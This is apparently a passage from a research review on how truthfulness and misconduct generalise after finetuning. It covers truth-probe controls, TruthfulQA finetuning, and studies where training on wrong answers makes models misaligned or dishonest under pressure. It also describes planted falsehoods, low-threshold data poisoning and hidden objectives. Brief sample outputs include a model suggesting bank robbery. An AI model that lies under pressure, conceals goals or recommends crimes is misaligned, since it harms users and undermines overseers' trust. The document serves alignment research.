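*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* also shows how much the choice of layer can matter. For a model that had been trained to remove hazardous knowledge, the best layer gave a recognition score of 0.39. When the researchers chose the layer without using the test data, the score fell to 0.30, no better than the 0.34 for unknown items. A direct check of whether the probe still worked on that model gave 0.75, so missing knowledge is a more likely explanation than a broken probe.

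| Control | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Validate the probe in the same format and at the same layer as the main test | Llama's truth probe fell to chance at some layers when plain text became chat |
| Vary the speaker and the truth of the claim separately, including over long conversations | A probe trained to withstand opposite day still reversed when Gemma argued a position |
| Use more than two options, and train on honest answers before testing on concealed ones | With two options, a probe can detect a lie's output and reverse it |
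| Include right and wrong answers that the model wrote to the same question | Accuracy fell from 83% on templates to 59% on Llama's trivia answers |
| Include unknown subjects with both familiar and invented names | Two-class probes confidently classified statements about invented cities |
| Compare with output probabilities, wording, question difficulty and another model's activations | Accurate probes sometimes added almost nothing to these simpler signals |
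| Choose layers without the test data, and correct for the number tried | Picking the best layer raised a recognition score from 0.30 to 0.39 |
| Test transfer and causal influence separately | A two-direction probe steered answers well but transferred less reliably |

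## Finetuning on true or false answers and testing on other topics

A truth probe may transfer between topics without any change in the model's answers. In 2023, Joshi and colleagues used finetuning to test the answers themselves. If the truthful persona hypothesis is correct, a model trained on true answers about some subjects will become more truthful on others.

### From blood types to the climate

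Joshi and colleagues finetuned Alpaca on true answers to a random 80% of the questions in TruthfulQA and tested it on the other 164. In a separate run, they finetuned it on false answers to the same training questions. One training fact is that blood type has no influence on personality, and one test fact is that a single day's weather does not reflect the climate. Knowing the first fact doesn't help a model answer the question about the second, so they attribute any improvement to a general change in behaviour.

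As controls, Joshi and colleagues finetuned Alpaca on the same number of questions from TriviaQA and from MS MARCO, a collection of search-engine questions. Few of these questions have a popular false answer. They graded the TruthfulQA answers both with an automatic judge and by hand. For a harder test, they used 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, BIG-Bench, after removing any that resembled TruthfulQA's. The table gives the share of truthful answers after each kind of finetuning. The 95% margins of error are about 4 to 8 points on TruthfulQA and 10 to 11 points on the separate misconceptions.

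| Test | No finetuning | True answers | False answers | TriviaQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, automatic judge | 39.0% | 74.4% | 9.8% | 24.4% | 37.8% |
| TruthfulQA, human graders | 31.7% | 58.0% | 6.7% | 15.2% | 21.3% |
| Separate misconceptions, human graders | 54.2% | 59.4% | 30.7% | 45.3% | 49.2% |

Finetuning produced large changes in both directions on TruthfulQA. Training on true answers raised truthfulness by 35 points according to the judge and 26 according to the human graders, who were stricter with every model. Neither control improved Alpaca's score, so general practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain.

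Joshi and colleagues also left whole groups of categories out of training: misconceptions (104 questions), specialised fields such as law and economics (283), and falsehoods such as myths and conspiracy theories (104). Alpaca became more truthful on the omitted categories too, and did nearly as well on them as when trained on every category.

Finetuning needed little data. Training on 20% of the questions, or about 160, worked as well as training on 80%, and even 5% produced a substantial gain. Putting 20 examples in the prompt without finetuning also produced a substantial gain, but putting in 10 did not. Joshi and colleagues expected a small amount of data to be enough if finetuning brings out a persona the model already has. But a model could also learn a simple answering habit from a few dozen examples.

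The results on the separate misconceptions are much weaker. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the margin of error on the difference between 54.2% and 59.4% is

1.96 × √(0.542 × 0.458/83 + 0.594 × 0.406/83) ≈ 0.15

The gain is therefore 5 points, with a margin of error of 15. Compared with the two controls, it is 10 to 14 points, which is still within that margin. The fall after training on false answers is 24 points, with the same margin, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. These figures show that untruthfulness carried over to the second benchmark, but they don't establish that truthfulness did. A question-by-question comparison could be more precise.

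### A habit of saying no

The benchmark introduced in *TruthfulQA* (2021) is meant only for models that have not been given examples of its questions and answers. Finetuning on the answers lets a model learn how true answers tend to be worded, including how often they contain "no".

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, measured how well an answer's wording predicts whether it is true. They described each answer by six features, including its length and its numbers of negations and hedging words. A simple classifier that used only these features correctly labelled 69% of answers as true or false. Without the count of negations, its accuracy fell to 62.5%. According to the project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

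Answering "no" to every question therefore couldn't produce a score of 74%. Alpaca might reach that score if it learned to reject whatever a question takes for granted or to choose the less exciting answer. Either habit would work on the categories left out of training, because the same people wrote those questions in the same style. Training on false answers would instead teach Alpaca to accept false premises.

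The table shows that training on correct trivia answers unexpectedly lowered Alpaca's truthfulness from 39% to 24%. Trivia questions almost always have true premises and short, direct answers, so Alpaca may have learned to answer without questioning the premise. Joshi and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Namjoo and colleagues tested whether training on TruthfulQA can teach misleading cues by writing 131 new pairs of answers with the usual wording reversed. The false answers were long, hedged and negative, and the true ones were plain positive statements. They trained nine classifiers on TruthfulQA answers, each using representations from a different language model. Five scored below chance on the reversed pairs. The one based on Llama 3.2 3B was right 27% of the time, compared with 63% on naturally worded pairs. Removing the 314 most revealing pairs from the training data raised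 its score on the reversed pairs to 45%.

These classifiers chose between written answers, while Alpaca wrote its own, so their results don't prove that Alpaca learned the same cues. Models that haven't been trained on the benchmark also don't seem to exploit a different shortcut, which is to pick the odd one out among the options. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, addresses this flaw with a two-option version, on which nearly all models scored higher. But a model trained on hundreds of the answers has more opportunity to learn shortcuts.

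Questions with true premises can show whether a model is truthful or habitually denies claims. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found this habit of denial in Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 post-trained on public data, in *Chunky Post-Training*. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples reject false claims about inventors.

| Question | A model that checks the premise | A model that always denies it |
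|---|---|---|
| When did James Watt invent the airplane? | Right to deny it | Right to deny it |
| When did Benjamin Franklin invent the lightning rod? | Right to answer | Wrong to deny it |

Tülu 3 replied that Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained further models with different numbers of these examples. Either removing rejections of false claims or adding correct answers about real inventors made the models reject fewer true claims. In every case, the models still rejected over 90% of false claims, so a test with only false premises would have missed the wrongly rejected true ones. A model can reject a true claim even when it can produce the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13.

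An older experiment suggests that training only on matched pairs of questions is not enough. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, had people write 2,365 questions with false premises and change each one as little as possible to make its premise true. For example, they replaced Edison with Bill Gates in "List a software that is developed by Edison". After training on 256 pairs, the 11-billion-parameter model MACAW distinguished the two kinds with 79% accuracy. But it also called an average of 23.9% of ordinary science questions "tricky", which it had never done before training. Mixing ordinary questions into the training reduced this to 1.8% and lowered accuracy on the pairs by only about one point.

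A repeat of the Alpaca experiment should therefore include matched pairs, ordinary questions, and truths that sound false, such as the length of a day on Mercury. If Alpaca had learned to be truthful, it would improve on questions with false premises without getting worse on the others.

### Wrong advice in one field, misconduct in others

Most work since 2025 has trained models on wrong answers and tested for harmful behaviour on other topics. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4o on advice about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each field they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They also finetuned on insecure code.

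The researchers then asked the finetuned models 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that expressed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on wrong answers in each field caused this kind of misalignment, but training on correct answers did not. A version of GPT-4o without safety training behaved similarly. The effect also appeared in OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini when the researchers rewarded wrong answers through reinforcement learning, without giving it examples to copy.

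A model can give harmful advice, such as to rob a bank, without making a false statement. Wang and colleagues separated the two behaviours by strengthening individual features in GPT-4o's activations. Strengthening a feature they call the "toxic persona" made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it state more falsehoods, while strengthening a feature linked to satire did increase factual errors. A rise in misconduct therefore doesn't show that untruthfulness has spread.

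In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured something closer to truthfulness. They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct or wrong answers in mathematics and medicine, and on secure or insecure code. Their main test, MASK, elicits a model's belief and then pressures the model to say something else, for example to reassure customers about a product found to contain harmful substances. A model counts as honest if it sticks to its belief.

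In one part of MASK, honesty was 56.9% after training on correct mathematics and 34.3% after training on wrong mathematics. For medicine, the scores were 55.1% and 38.0%. On requests for disinformation, training on insecure code lowered honesty from 71.2% to 36.8%, but training on wrong mathematics raised it. A model that sincerely believes a myth can do well on MASK, so a drop in its score means it became less honest, not necessarily less accurate.

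It is unclear how much wrong data is needed to make a model misaligned or dishonest. Wang and colleagues saw misalignment when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, mixing 1% of bad medical advice into ordinary training data lowered honesty by a quarter in Qwen2.5 7B and by 8% in Llama. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports substantial dishonesty when 1% to 5% of the samples in the mixture are bad.

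The evidence for these low thresholds is weak. On a second test, Llama's rate of deception was 25.7% with no bad data, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. If small amounts of bad data reliably increased deception on that test, the rate should not have fallen at 5%.

### Harmless answers that the model knows are wrong

Bad medical or legal advice could hurt someone, so a model finetuned on it may learn malice rather than falsehood. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, removed most of this ambiguity by using harmless questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They had a language model sort wrong answers into five levels of wrongness. In one trivia example, the mildest wrong answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid and the most extreme has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

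They finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level. After the model was trained on wrong mathematics, 4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned at the mildest level and over 60% at the most extreme. The other three fields showed the same pattern. On new questions in the field it had trained on, the model wrote answers about as wrong as its training data. But when choosing between written options, it still gave the true one a higher probability.

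The training hardly affected the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. This score can't show whether false answering spread to other fields, as misconduct did, because the model preferred the truth in multiple-choice questions even on the subjects where its written answers were false. To find out, the researchers would need to ask open questions in the other fields.

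Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think misalignment results when a model asserts what it does not believe. They tested this by training a model to give a false outcome for each of 12 recent events. One set of training answers came from a model told to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. Another came from a model given a coherent story in which that outcome was true. The researchers removed these instructions before training. The first set caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Among the models trained on that set, misalignment was highest where a truth probe still favoured the real outcome (*r* = 0.96).

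The correlation is strong, but the two sets of answers differ enough in wording for a simple classifier to tell them apart. A model told to conceal a lie may leave signs of evasiveness in its answers, and another model could learn from those signs.

The effect of how wrong the answers are also seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' results, in which subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Grading may explain part of the difference, because Wang and colleagues treated absurd answers as incoherent and resampled them, and models trained on obvious errors gave absurd answers more often.

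### Truthfulness, caution and character

Finetuning can spread several kinds of behaviour that look alike on a single benchmark.

| What spreads | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | The model gives more true answers, including surprising ones, and accepts true premises |
| Denial | It rejects more false premises but also more true ones |
| Caution | It says "I don't know" more often, perhaps even when it knows the answer |
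| Honesty | It states what it believes under pressure, whether or not the belief is correct |
| Character | Its conduct changes in conversations that have nothing to do with facts |

TruthfulQA counts a non-committal answer such as "I have no comment" as truthful, so caution alone can raise a model's score. Joshi and colleagues didn't report how often Alpaca's answers were informative.

Training in one subject can also affect how cautious a model is in others. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) studies models that became less likely to admit ignorance after finetuning on a specialised task. Its method restores their earlier behaviour while largely preserving the new skill, which suggests that the models could still recognise what they didn't know but admitted it less often.

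*Spilling the Beans* (2025) provides the best evidence that honesty generalises. It trained models to admit their errors on simple tasks, and they then became more honest in very different situations, where they had to disclose a hidden objective. The objectives came from the prompt, so models might be less open about goals they had acquired in training. A model could also get better at admitting mistakes without making fewer of them, for example in its answers about vaccines.

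Controls are especially important here because training on ordinary data can also raise honesty scores. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested ways to make Qwen3 models more honest about politically sensitive subjects that they censor. Several datasets designed to teach honesty worked, but so did Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. When the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote Alpaca's answers to the same instructions, the scores stayed near the baseline. The paper suggests that the original answers may have taught the models non-Chinese values. If so, the models adopted values that happened to conflict with the censorship, and may not have become more honest in general.

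Finetuning can also spread good behaviour to contexts where it is wrong. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes finetuning models on responses that were right in one context, then testing them in another where the same behaviour was wrong. Misaligned responses rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality, depending on the model, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy. Every training response was appropriate in its original context, as were the rejections of false inventions in Tülu 3's training data.

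### Is falsehood easier to spread?

In the Alpaca experiment, training on false answers changed truthfulness more than training on true answers did. Odds give a fairer comparison than percentages when one score starts closer to its limit. According to the human grades, training on true answers multiplied the odds of a truthful TruthfulQA answer by about 3, while training on false answers divided them by about 6.5. On the separate misconceptions, training on true answers multiplied the odds by 1.2, and training on false answers divided them by 2.7.

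The difference in outcomes is real, but it doesn't show that untruthfulness generalises more readily. TruthfulQA notes that its scores depend on both knowledge and a "truthful orientation". If Alpaca knew the right answer to only 65% of the test questions, training on true answers to other questions could hardly raise its score above 65%. But a model can give a false answer whether or not it knows the true one.

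The studies of misconduct have the opposite limit, because ordinary GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers to Wang and colleagues' questions, and training on correct advice could therefore hardly improve it. They also finetuned a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. Within 35 training steps on secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice, from an unrelated field, left only 0.5%. With further training, though, the model that received health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one that received secure code, so good data from another field corrected the model's general answers more completely than its coding.

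Individual false facts are harder to remove than general bad behaviour. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained models to give wrong capital cities, then continued training on data that left out the affected countries. In one experiment with Qwen, answers giving a planted city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals suppressed the false answers. Good data on other subjects may therefore repair a model's general behaviour but leave planted falsehoods that each need their own correction.

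There is also some evidence from mathematics that models need less training to learn errors than to learn correct methods. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026), models needed 2,000 correct examples per problem type to reach 90% accuracy but learned many misconceptions from far fewer, though others took significantly more. The comparison may also favour errors, because a misconception often changes only one step of a method the model has already learned. Learning the errors made the models worse at solving problems correctly, but adding correct examples to the training data restored most of the lost accuracy without removing the misconceptions.

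Researchers have more evidence of false answers spreading to other topics than of true answers doing so, but this does not yet show that models generalise falsehood more readily. *Spilling the Beans* notes that there is little work on how honesty generalises, while many studies have looked for the spread of bad behaviour. A fair comparison would use only questions whose answers the model knows, start from a model that answers about half of them truthfully, and train one copy on true answers and another on an equal number of false answers in the same style. Both copies would then have equal room to change on the other subjects.
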